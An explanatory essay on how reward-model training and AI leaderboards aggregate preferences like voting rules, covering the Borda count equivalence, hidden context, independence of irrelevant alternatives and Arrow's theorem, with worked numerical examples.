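# Strategic manipulation and irrelevant alternatives when AI systems aggregate preferences by voting rules

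## Voting rules and where AI systems use them

A voting rule is a procedure for turning the preferences of several voters into one choice or one ranking. Elections are the most familiar use, but the mathematics does not require the voters to be citizens or the options to be politicians, and many AI systems contain a voting rule. A company that trains a chatbot on many people's judgements has to merge them into one standard. A public leaderboard of language models merges a very large number of individual votes into one ranking. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, list auctions, ranking systems and chatbot training among the places where voting rules are used, often without anyone having examined them as voting rules.

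Social choice theorists, who study voting rules mathematically, have long catalogued the ways a rule can fail or reward people for manipulating it. The question is how many of these faults also occur in AI systems that use voting rules.

### Five ballots, two winners

A *voter* is any person or thing whose preferences are counted, and an *alternative* is one of the options. In the textbook case, each voter ranks all the alternatives from best to worst, and the collection of these rankings is the *profile*. A voting rule takes a profile and returns a winner or a ranking.

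Under *plurality*, the simplest rule, the alternative with the most first places wins, and the rest of each ballot has no effect. The *Borda count*, named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda, uses the whole ballot. Each voter gives an alternative one point for every alternative ranked below it, and the points are added up across voters. With three alternatives, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none.

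A *Condorcet winner* is an alternative that beats every other one in a head-to-head majority vote. Some voting rules always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one, but the Borda count does not. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last.

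| | Points from the 2 voters (red, green, blue) | Points from the 3 voters (blue, red, green) | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 7 |
| Blue | 2 × 0 = 0 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 6 |
| Green | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 |

Red wins the Borda count, but blue is the Condorcet winner because it beats both red and green by three votes to two. A majority of voters also rank blue first, so it would win under plurality.

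The same scores can also be read as win rates. Each of the five voters implicitly compares red with two rivals, which makes ten comparisons, and red wins seven of them. Blue wins six of its ten and green two. Red's *average win rate* is therefore 70 per cent, blue's 60 and green's 20. Average win rate always ranks the alternatives in the same order as Borda score, because it is the Borda score divided by a constant. So anyone who ranks options by the share of comparisons they win is running a Borda count, even if they call it something else, provided every option has been compared with every other equally often.

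Red is not obviously the wrong answer. Nobody ranks it last, while two of the five voters rank blue last, and a defender of Borda would say that a group ought to want this kind of compromise. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue instead that a system that claims to follow majority preferences should return blue. This disagreement can't be settled by arithmetic, but the arithmetic does show that red's victory depends on where voters place green, an option that nobody ranks first.

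Always electing the Condorcet winner doesn't solve the problem either, because there may not be one. Suppose one voter ranks red, blue, green, a second ranks green, red, blue and a third ranks blue, green, red. Then red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two to one. The Borda count ties all three colours at three points.

### Learning from human feedback

The most studied AI system that aggregates preferences is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. It starts with a language model that has already learned to produce text. The model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and human annotators pick the best one. The developer uses many of these picks to train a second model, the *reward model*, which scores any response. The developer then trains the language model further to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with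 a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) still describes RLHF as the standard approach for frontier models. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the contents of Claude Opus 5's training corpus.

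The step from picks to scores usually goes through the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical model from 1952. If response A has score $r_A$ and response B has score $r_B$, the model puts the chance that an annotator prefers A at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}.$$

The chance that one option is picked over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means about 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. If the data contained only the five voters' choices between blue and red, blue would win 60 per cent of them and end up with a lead of about 0.41.

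The formula has one score per response and no term for who is judging, so two annotators who want different things from a chatbot look the same as one annotator who sometimes makes mistakes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that the usual method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. That is reasonable when the question is which of two sums is correct. When people want different things, fitting one score per response to everyone's judgments settles the disagreement by some rule. Under idealised conditions that rule is the Borda count, as the next section shows.

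Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should choose this rule deliberately. (*Alignment* is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values.) The position paper, which draws on a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley, reports no experiments. Its most concrete suggestion is to have a jury rank each set of responses, instead of the usual single annotator. An explicit voting rule would merge the jury's rankings, and the reward model would learn from the merged ranking.

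Conitzer and colleagues show that the choice of rule matters with an example of 23 voters and three alternatives, in which the Borda count and two other established rules each elect a different winner. They also identify near-duplicate responses and annotators who misreport what they think as particular dangers for RLHF. So far, the proposal seems to have affected research more than practice. Two years later, Wojtowicz and colleagues write that RLHF largely avoids the question of how to reconcile people's preferences, and that what should replace it remains unclear.

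### Who votes, and on what

In reward-model training, the voters are the annotators. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular language models, typically through specialist vendors, and some companies also ask users to choose between two responses during a conversation. Other AI models supply part of the feedback, but the companies do not publish how much.

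The alternatives are the possible responses to a prompt, but an annotator sees only the few that the developer's model generated. The developer controls the prompts, the responses shown, how they are paired and the screen on which they appear. The developer and the vendor also agree on detailed written instructions about what counts as better, which have no counterpart in an ordinary election. The annotator only chooses between the responses. Some interfaces also let annotators mark how strongly they prefer a response on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training.

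Leaderboards look more like elections. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models side by side, and presses one of four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, or both are bad (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The models' names appear only after the vote. The published score is a rescaled Bradley–Terry score (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025).

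The voters here are whoever chooses to take part. The vote log that Chen and colleagues analysed identifies voters only by a scrambled network address, and the Arena data behind *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) do not identify voters at all, so one person may have cast many votes.

The alternatives are the models, and their developers decide which to enter. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* allows a developer to test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels before making any public. Arena draws the pairs, with at least one publicly available model in every battle, and may retire models. An earlier version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), mentions sampling new and leading public models more often. Arena says it reweights the votes so that uneven sampling does not bias the scores.

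Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached 100 million dollars in annualised revenue. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Hacking* that rankings like Arena's affect which models people use, what the press writes, where funding goes and ultimately what developers earn.

Voters can also be AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with some independence. Developers run groups of these agents and have them choose an answer or a plan by vote, often from proposals the agents wrote themselves. When one developer runs the whole group, that developer sets every agent's instructions and picks the counting rule, and the agents have no obvious reason to work against one another. But when the agents act for different people or firms, each person or firm controls a ballot and has a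 stake in the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating ethical principles as voters, each of which ranks an AI system's possible outputs by its own standard.

An AI mediator takes the opinions of a group and produces a text that the group could accept. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, discussed in a later section, is the prominent example. A mediator may predict how people would vote instead of collecting their ballots. Conitzer and colleagues describe a design that shows how this can work, though they propose it for chatbots in general. For each prompt, a language model drafts many candidate responses, a second model predicts how a representative set of people would rate each one, and a voting rule picks the winner from the predicted ratings. The operator of such a system supplies both the alternatives and the estimate of what people think of them, so participants have influence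 only through the opinions and past ratings used to make the predictions.

Recommender systems, which choose what a shop, video site or social network shows each user, fit the voting model least closely. The voters are the users, the alternatives are the items, and the ballots are ratings, purchases and clicks. Sellers and creators control which items enter the catalogue, while the platform controls which of them each user sees and can therefore vote on. Clicks are also poor evidence of what a user prefers. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a smart pantry that records what its owner eats. The owner takes the Doritos whenever they are within reach, but might still prefer to eat something healthier.

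Nearly all of these systems differ from the textbook setting in that no voter ranks every option. An annotator or Arena visitor compares two options at a time, and the system's operator has to estimate the full preference profile from these comparisons.

### Four points of influence

Someone who wants a different result can change the list of alternatives, the ballots, the comparisons, or how the options are presented. After establishing the link to the Borda count, the report covers these in that order.

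Changing the list means adding, copying or withdrawing alternatives while voters' opinions of the existing options, and their honest reports of them, stay the same. This can happen without a manipulator. Halpern and colleagues note that a language model asked for several responses tends to produce the same answer in many wordings, so the list fills with near-duplicates.

Voters can change the ballots by misreporting their preferences, or one person can do so by casting votes in the name of many. The options and the voters' real preferences stay the same.

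Because voters see options in pairs, whoever decides which pairs come up, how often, in what order and on which prompts can shift the result even when every voter answers sincerely. Arena visitors have a little of this power because they write the prompts. Someone who wants to help a model that is unusually good at Amharic can write in Amharic and then vote honestly, a tactic Fleisig and colleagues call strategic prompting.

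Presentation can change votes without making them insincere. An annotator may sincerely prefer the longer or more neatly formatted of two equally good responses, and might well have picked the other if the formatting had been reversed. Lambert lists length, formatting and the opening words of a response among the known sources of this bias. In reward-model training, the developer most directly controls presentation, through the interface and the instructions. A model's writing style also influences voters, and on a leaderboard the company that entered the model controls that style.

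## How training a reward model becomes a Borda count

To train a reward model, a developer picks a *loss function*, a formula that measures how badly a set of scores fits the annotators' choices, and adjusts the scores to make the loss as low as possible. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that under idealised conditions the scores with the lowest loss rank the responses in the same order as the Borda count.

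The central equation long predates chatbots. Halpern and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry later found it independently. These early versions assumed that the Bradley–Terry model described the choices correctly. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to annotators who disagree, where that assumption usually fails.

### From the loss to the ranking

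Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of comparisons between responses $a$ and $b$ that $a$ wins, and let $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The Bradley–Terry chance that $a$ beats $b$ is then $\sigma(r_a - r_b)$. The usual loss is

$$L(r) = -\sum_{a \neq b} p(a,b)\,\log \sigma(r_a - r_b) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a r_a^2 .$$

The first sum includes each pair twice, once in each order. It is large when the scores give a low probability to choices that annotators often made. The second term is a small penalty on extreme scores, and $\lambda$ sets its size. Without this penalty, the loss may have no minimum. For example, if one response wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as that response's score rises without limit.

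Now change the score of one response, $a$, and hold the others fixed. Only the pairs that include $a$ matter. The slope of $\log \sigma(t)$ is $1-\sigma(t)$, so each such pair contributes $\sigma(r_a - r_b) - p(a,b)$ to the slope of the loss, which is the predicted share of wins minus the actual share. At the minimum the total slope is zero, and therefore

$$\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b) = \lambda r_a + \sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b).$$

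The left side is $a$'s average win rate multiplied by its number of rivals. The right side is the number of wins that the scores predict for $a$, plus the penalty term. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an equivalent set of equations, one per response, which together determine the scores.

The right-hand side still differs slightly from one response to the next, because no response appears in its own list of rivals. To remove the difference, add one half to both sides, as if each response had tied with itself. The right-hand side becomes $G(r_a)$, where

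$$G(t) = \lambda t + \sum_{b} \sigma(t - r_b)$$

and the sum now covers every response. $G$ is the same function for all of them, and it always rises with $t$. So a response with a higher score must have a higher average win rate, and the reverse holds too. Since average win rate and Borda score give the same order, the reward model ranks the responses by Borda count.

### The five voters again

Across the five voters who ranked three colours, red wins an average of 1.4 of its 2 comparisons, blue 1.2 and green 0.4. Solving the equations with a negligible penalty and green's score set to 0 gives scores of 1.55 for red and 1.24 for blue.

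| Pair | Voters who prefer the first colour | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Every pairwise prediction is wrong, but each colour's predicted wins add up to the correct total. Red's, for example, are 0.58 + 0.82 = 1.4. To match these totals, the scores have to imply that most people prefer red to blue, when most prefer blue. Blue led red by 0.41 when the data contained only blue–red comparisons, but it trails by 0.31 once the comparisons with green are added.

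The next stage of training can enlarge such a gap. According to Halpern and colleagues, in the ideal case this stage multiplies the language model's original probability for each response by $e^{kr}$, where $r$ is the response's score and $k$ sets how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. If the original model produced red and blue equally often, $k = 1$ would make red about 1.4 times as likely as blue, and $k = 10$ would make it about 21 times as likely.

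### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often, that the data are unlimited, and that the reward function can give each response any score.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the theorem also holds when the developer draws both responses independently from any fixed distribution. A response's Borda score is then its chance of beating a response drawn at random from that distribution, so responses that the language model produces often count for more as opponents. If the developer chooses pairs in other ways, two responses can face different mixes of opponents, and the equivalence no longer holds. A later section covers who can exploit this.

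With limited data, the ranking follows the win rates in the sample. Suppose a large population splits between the two colour rankings in the same proportions as the five voters. If randomly chosen members made ten comparisons of each pair, blue would finish ahead of red about a quarter of the time by chance.

Real reward models are neural networks that have to score responses they have never seen, so they cannot set each score separately. As a result, their rankings need not match the Borda ranking. They can even rank a response below one that every annotator thinks is worse, as the section on clones explains.

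If the pooled choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, the theorem is true but harmless, because the Borda order and the majority order are the same and the reward model recovers both. The two orders can differ only when people's disagreements do not fit on a single scale.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects an annotator's choice but that the reward model does not receive as input. Examples include the annotator's identity, the standard the annotator was applying, facts available to the annotator but not to the model, and ordinary mistakes. By the theorem, the reward model combines all of these by Borda count. As a result, annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences, which a later section discusses.

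The paper's main example is a hypothetical chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Most of the customers are well off and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. The majority gain slightly, while some poorer students never find out how they could afford college.

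Suppose that 80 per cent of customers each lose 1 unit of benefit by reading about the grant and the other 20 per cent each gain 20. Including the information loses 80 per cent of the comparisons, yet it adds 3.2 units per customer on average. With only two options, the Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote, so a rule that always elected the Condorcet winner would also leave the information out. Both rules fail here because a comparison records which option someone prefers but not by how much.

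### Ranks instead of amounts

Economists call the benefit that someone gets from an option its *utility*, and a common standard for group decisions is to choose the option with the highest average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count instead converts each person's utility for an option into that option's percentile in the person's ranking, and then averages the percentiles. A favourite that is far better than the runner-up gets no more credit than one that is barely better. That hurts the poorer students, but it also stops a small group with extreme preferences from dominating everyone else, so it is not always a fault.

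The two standards agree when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. They can disagree even when a majority prefers the option with the highest average utility to each alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three options. Option A gives 60 per cent of people a utility of 10 and the rest 0. B gives 90 per cent of people 3 and the other 10 per cent, who all get 0 from A, a utility of 1. C gives everyone 2. A has the highest average utility (6, against 2.8 for B and 2 for C) and beats each rival with 60 per cent of the vote. But B beats C with 90 per cent, so B's average win rate is 65 per cent and A's is 60, and the reward model ranks B first.

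A better algorithm cannot solve this in general, because the comparisons do not contain the necessary information. Suppose that in each of two populations, half the users prefer response B to response A. In the first, B is worth 3 more than A to its supporters and 1 less to its opponents, for an average gain of 1. In the second, B is worth 1 more to its supporters and 3 less to its opponents, for an average loss of 1. The comparisons split evenly in both populations, however many the developer collects, so any method that picks the better response for one population picks the worse response for the other. Procaccia and colleagues prove that when two annotators choose between two responses with some randomness, any method's estimate of the average scores can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount.

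An even split may not mean that people disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether divided answers reflect lasting differences between people or come from forcing a choice on those with no clear preference. Collecting more than one comparison from each annotator can help resolve some of this ambiguity. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mix of opinions in the population.

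*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates the *distortion* of a method, which is the best possible average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, for the worst possible population. Utilities range from 0 to 1, and a parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably users choose the option with the higher utility. At $\beta = 4$, a user picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 about 98 per cent of the time. Even then, no method that gets one comparison from each user can guarantee more than about half of the best average utility. For large $\beta$, the unavoidable distortion is about $\beta/2$, while the Borda count's is at least about $\beta$. We can infer little about a typical population from these worst cases, but they separate the loss from using comparisons at all from the extra loss from using Borda.

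*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that the same problem can arise without any disagreement between people. In its analysis, the voters are questions, and the alternatives are strategies a language model could use to answer them. The model in the paper's example cannot tell three questions apart, so it has to use one strategy for all of them. The utilities below are illustrative values that fit the example.

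| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

C is the best strategy overall, but it never comes first on any question, and the Borda count picks A. This is a little surprising, because Borda is known for favouring compromises, but C gets the same points for coming second however close it is to first.

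Zhao and colleagues think that careful reasoning may be a strategy of this kind. They selected two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, one of which included *backtracking*, where the model stops to reconsider and changes course. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, preferred the direct answer in a large majority of cases. This is suggestive, but the judge was a model, and using only correct answers leaves out the questions where backtracking determines whether the answer is right. As a remedy, they cite a result from voting theory that adding a small number of numerical ratings to the comparisons can keep the distortion below a fixed limit.

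### Two standards in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran experiments, with models that are now several generations old. In a simulation, they placed options on a line from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 had a utility equal to their position. The rest had an equal chance of being worth double their position or nothing, so every option's average utility still equalled its position. An option at 0.79 wins about 89 per cent of its comparisons, while the option at 1 wins only about 55 per cent, so the option at 1 has a lower Borda count despite its higher average utility. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, not the average utility.

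Their larger experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. In half of it, annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest response, and in the other half the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, starting from Meta's Llama 2 7B. They tested these models on 187 pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair contained one safe and one harmful response.

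A newer method, *distributional preference learning*, trains the reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range is a sign of hidden context. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another assigns probabilities to ten score levels. A risk-averse developer can then rank responses by a score near the bottom of the range (the first percentile), which penalises responses that do well by one standard and badly by another.

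| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Picks the more helpful response on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

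The reward model trained on a mix of the two standards scored the harmful response higher a quarter of the time. The best risk-averse version roughly halved that rate but lost two points in helpfulness. The new method also detected the mixture. In its mean-and-variance version, the responses themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for both together.

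According to the paper's appendix, the context was not really hidden in the original dataset. The harmlessness half consisted mostly of prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, so reward models could tell from the prompt which standard applied. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. This makes the experiment good evidence of what happens when a reward model cannot tell which standard an annotator used, but weaker evidence that this was happening in practice. The result is also not specific to the Borda count, since many other ways of averaging the two standards would give a figure between 3.7 and 52.4 per cent.

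Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, have since found a weakness in the mean-and-variance version. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves the predicted choices the same, so comparisons alone cannot determine their scale. The risk-averse ranking does not change either, because the percentiles stay in the same order, but the size of a variance cannot be interpreted by itself. Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra labels per response, which record whether its quality passes a low threshold and a higher one. They report better reward models on four datasets where annotators or AI judges disagree, though their extra labels came from other reward models and AI judges.

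### One annotator per comparison

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF works well because it does respect majorities in practice. Labels are expensive, so developers usually pay one annotator for each comparison. Xiao and colleagues prove that if each pair of responses to a prompt is judged by exactly one annotator, and the reward function can take any value, the reward model always ranks the Condorcet winner first when there is one.

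With one label per pair, each $p(a,b)$ is either 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score is the number of rivals it beats. A response that beats all its rivals has the highest possible score, and no other response can match it.

The premise is plausible. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2022 description of its procedure, in which an annotator ranked four to nine responses to a prompt. The evidence from public data is mixed. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), PRISM has one participant per conversation and MultiPref has four annotators per comparison, but few datasets keep several people's separate labels.

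The weak point is the word "majority", because with one label per pair the majority is one person. Suppose a separately chosen random member of the large population that prefers blue to red by 60 to 40 judges each pair of colours. Blue wins both of its comparisons 36 per cent of the time, and red wins both of its comparisons 40 per cent of the time. In the remaining 24 per cent, the labels form a cycle and all three colours get the same score. The theorem holds in all these cases, yet the colour that most people want comes first less often than red. If one annotator judges all three pairs, blue comes first 60 per cent of the time, but only because 60 per cent of annotators rank it first.

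A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. Suppose that thousands of prompts raise the same disagreement, and that the model gives matching responses the same score each time. The single labels then add up to the population's win rates, such as 40 per cent for red over blue, and the model again ranks the responses by Borda count, with red first. So the result of Xiao and colleagues applies to prompts taken one at a time, but a reward model is meant to generalise across prompts. They call RLHF's tendency to follow majorities "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labels.

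For developers who can afford several labels per comparison, they recommend keeping only the majority's choice, which Halpern and colleagues report many prominent systems already do. Training then follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in majority votes. If the whole population voted on every pair, blue would win, but small panels are less reliable. With three random voters on each pair, blue beats red in 65 per cent of panels and green in the same share, while red beats blue in 35 per cent and green in all of them. Pooled over many prompts, red still leads, with an average of 1.35 wins to blue's 1.30. Only with panels of five does blue lead, by 1.37 to 1.32.

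## Independence of irrelevant alternatives: three conditions with one name

Maura-Rivero and colleagues object to RLHF because it violates *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), while Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, object because it assumes IIA. Both objections are correct, because they concern different conditions. Every version of IIA expresses the idea that a third option should not affect how two others compare, but the versions differ in what changes and in whose choices they describe.

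*Arrow's condition*, which the economist Kenneth Arrow introduced around 1950, keeps the list of alternatives fixed and compares two profiles. If every voter ranks x and y the same way in both profiles, the rule must rank x and y the same way in both. The rest of the voters' rankings may differ.

*Menu consistency* requires that if the rule picks x, it still picks x after one of the losing alternatives is removed, as long as the voters' preferences stay the same.

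*Luce's condition*, named after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, concerns a single chooser whose choices are partly random. Let $P(x \mid S)$ be the chance that the chooser picks x from the list $S$. For any two lists $S$ and $T$ that both contain x and y, the condition requires

$$\frac{P(x \mid S)}{P(y \mid S)} = \frac{P(x \mid T)}{P(y \mid T)}.$$

Someone who picks tea twice as often as coffee must go on doing so when juice is also available.

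### The five voters under each condition

In the five-voter example, two people rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green. The table gives the Borda scores for these ballots and for two variations.

| Situation | Red | Blue | Green | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ballots | 7 | 6 | 2 | Red |
| Green deleted from the list | 2 | 3 | – | Blue |
| Green kept, but red's two supporters rank it last | 7 | 8 | 0 | Blue |

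Deleting green turns a red win into a blue win, so the Borda count fails menu consistency. It also fails Arrow's condition, because in the bottom row red and blue have swapped places in the result, even though all three colours are still on the list and no voter has changed how they rank red against blue.

Under the Borda count, these two failures occur together. An option that everyone ranks last gives each of the others one extra point per voter, which affects their order no more than leaving it out would. So it does little harm that Maura-Rivero and colleagues define Arrow's condition but illustrate it by adding green to the list. Arrow's own example caused similar confusion. He imagined a candidate dying after the votes were cast, and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's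 *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out, the natural reading of this example is that the preferences stay the same and the list gets shorter, but Arrow's condition describes a different situation. Scholars still disagree about whether Arrow confused the two.

The difference matters for a reward model because its scores stay fixed after training. Suppose a developer trains on all three colours and later installs a filter that blocks green responses. Red and blue keep their scores of 1.55 and 1.24, so red still wins, as menu consistency requires. If the developer instead removes green from the data before training, blue wins. Arrow's condition fails either way, because the scores of red and blue depend on what annotators thought of green.

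We can test Luce's condition by treating the population as a single chooser whose choice is the favourite of a randomly drawn voter. The odds of red against blue are 2 to 3 with or without green on the list, so this pair satisfies the condition. Blue and green violate it, because the odds of blue against green are 3 to 2 when red is missing and its two supporters pick green, but nobody picks green when red is available.

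### A model that assumes one condition and breaks another

The Bradley–Terry model has Luce's condition built in. Its extension to longer lists, the *logit model*, gives response $a$ the chance

$$P(a \mid S) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{\sum_{b \in S} e^{r_b}}.$$

The denominator is the same for every option on the list, so it cancels when one option's probability is divided by another's. The odds of $a$ against $b$ are therefore $e^{r_a - r_b}$ on every list that includes both. With the scores fitted to the five voters, the odds of red against blue are about 1.36 to 1 whether or not green is available.

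But those scores came from data that included green. Luce's condition describes how the model turns scores into choices, and Arrow's describes how voters' preferences determine the ranking, so a reward model can satisfy Luce's condition and still violate Arrow's.

The conflict arises even though annotators see only pairs. Under Luce's condition, pairwise odds multiply, so the odds of red against green should equal the odds of red against blue times the odds of blue against green. For the five voters this gives 2/3 × 3/2 = 1, an even split, but all five prefer red to green. Training can fit these incompatible figures only approximately, and the resulting fit lifts red above blue.

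### Red buses, blue buses and chatbots

Luce's condition describes people badly when some of the options are alike. In the standard example, a commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. Luce's condition requires the odds of car against red bus to stay even, and the two buses are equally attractive, so each option gets a chance of one third, and the chance of driving falls from a half to a third. A real commuter would presumably still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses.

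Xu and colleagues make the same point with "dog", "cat" and "feline" as guesses at someone's favourite pet. They then show a problem that arises when annotators choose from lists of three or more responses and the developer fits a logit model to the choices. Suppose that 60 per cent of annotators want one kind of answer and 40 per cent another, and that nobody cares which answer of their preferred kind they get. Each list has two answers of the majority's kind and one of the minority's. The majority splits its choices evenly, so the three answers get 30, 30 and 40 per cent. To fit these shares, the model must score the minority's answer about 0.29 higher than either of the majority's. With only one answer of each kind per list, the majority's answer would have scored about 0.41 higher.

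A logit model with equal scores predicts that each kind of answer will win in proportion to its share of the list. The majority's preferred kind filled two thirds of the list but won only 60 per cent of the choices, so training lowers its score. In a pair with one answer of each kind, its share is a half, which any majority exceeds, so training raises its score.

Xu and colleagues prove a general version, which oddly implies that a language model can do worse after training because it started out better. In their simulations, the original model writes the majority's preferred kind of answer 80 per cent of the time. If it produces lists of four answers, the lists that contain both kinds average about 66 per cent majority-kind. That share is higher than the share of annotators who prefer that kind, which is 60 per cent, so with enough data the trained model almost always writes the minority's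 kind. The same happens with *direct preference optimisation*, a method that trains the language model on annotators' choices without a separate reward model.

They also ran an experiment with the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", which GPT-3.5 tends to answer briefly and GPT-4 more fully. They used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. In 70 per cent of cases, they asked it to choose an informative answer, and in the rest a concise one. It chose GPT-4's answers about 70 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on 800 pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70 per cent of new pairs. Another, trained on 800 lists of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, picked the preferred answer in fewer than half and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

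GPT-4's answers made up 75 per cent of each list and were chosen about 70 per cent of the time, so the reversal is what the theory predicts. Had they been chosen 80 per cent of the time, the theory would have predicted no reversal. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism, but it used lopsided lists and a single prompt, so it is weak evidence of how often developers run into the problem. Xu and colleagues say the flaw is not pronounced in the usual set-up, where a reward model learns from pairs. For longer lists, they suggest converting each choice into several pairwise ones, but warn that this may have its own flaws.

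Some other training methods fail even on pairwise choices. *Inclusive learning* is meant to make a model's responses reflect the variety of preferences in the population, and it scores each text by the probability the model gives it. Suppose again that opinion divides 60 to 40 and there are ten equivalent ways to write the majority's answer. To fit the pairwise choices, each majority text has to be 1.5 times as probable as each minority text. If there are also ten ways to write the minority's answer, the model gives the majority's answer 60 per cent of the time, as intended, but if there are a hundred ways to write the minority's answer, that share falls to 13 per cent. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, since there are more ways to word them.

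### Arrow's theorem

So Luce's condition can be a bad assumption about people. Arrow's condition has a different problem, which is that it conflicts with other modest requirements. Arrow's theorem concerns rules with these five properties:

- The rule accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always returns a ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- If every voter prefers x to y, it ranks x above y.
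- No voter is a *dictator*, whose every strict preference becomes the group's.
- It satisfies Arrow's condition.

If there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of voters, no rule has all five.

A special case with three voters and three colours shows why. Suppose the rule treats all voters alike and all colours alike, which is more than Arrow assumed. By Arrow's condition, the order of two colours depends only on the vote between them. Every two-to-one vote must therefore have the same effect, which is to rank the majority's colour higher, rank it lower, or tie the two colours. In the earlier cycle, red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two to one. Always ranking the majority's colour higher would reproduce that cycle, and always ranking it lower would reverse it, so every two-to-one vote must produce a tie. But suppose one voter ranks red, blue, green,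 a second ranks green, red, blue and a third ranks red, green, blue. Red beats green and green beats blue, each by two to one, so both pairs tie. Red and blue must then also tie, although all three voters prefer red to blue.

The Borda count violates Arrow's condition but satisfies the other four properties. Majority voting on each pair satisfies Arrow's condition but can produce cycles. A reward model can't satisfy the condition by allowing cycles, because it gives every response a number and numbers can't form a cycle. Any method that turns arbitrary rankings into scores, respects unanimity and has no dictator must therefore violate Arrow's condition. According to *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025), none of the ranked voting methods used in practice satisfy it. Critics who object that RLHF violates the condition therefore also need to show that some other method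 violates it less often or does less damage when it does.

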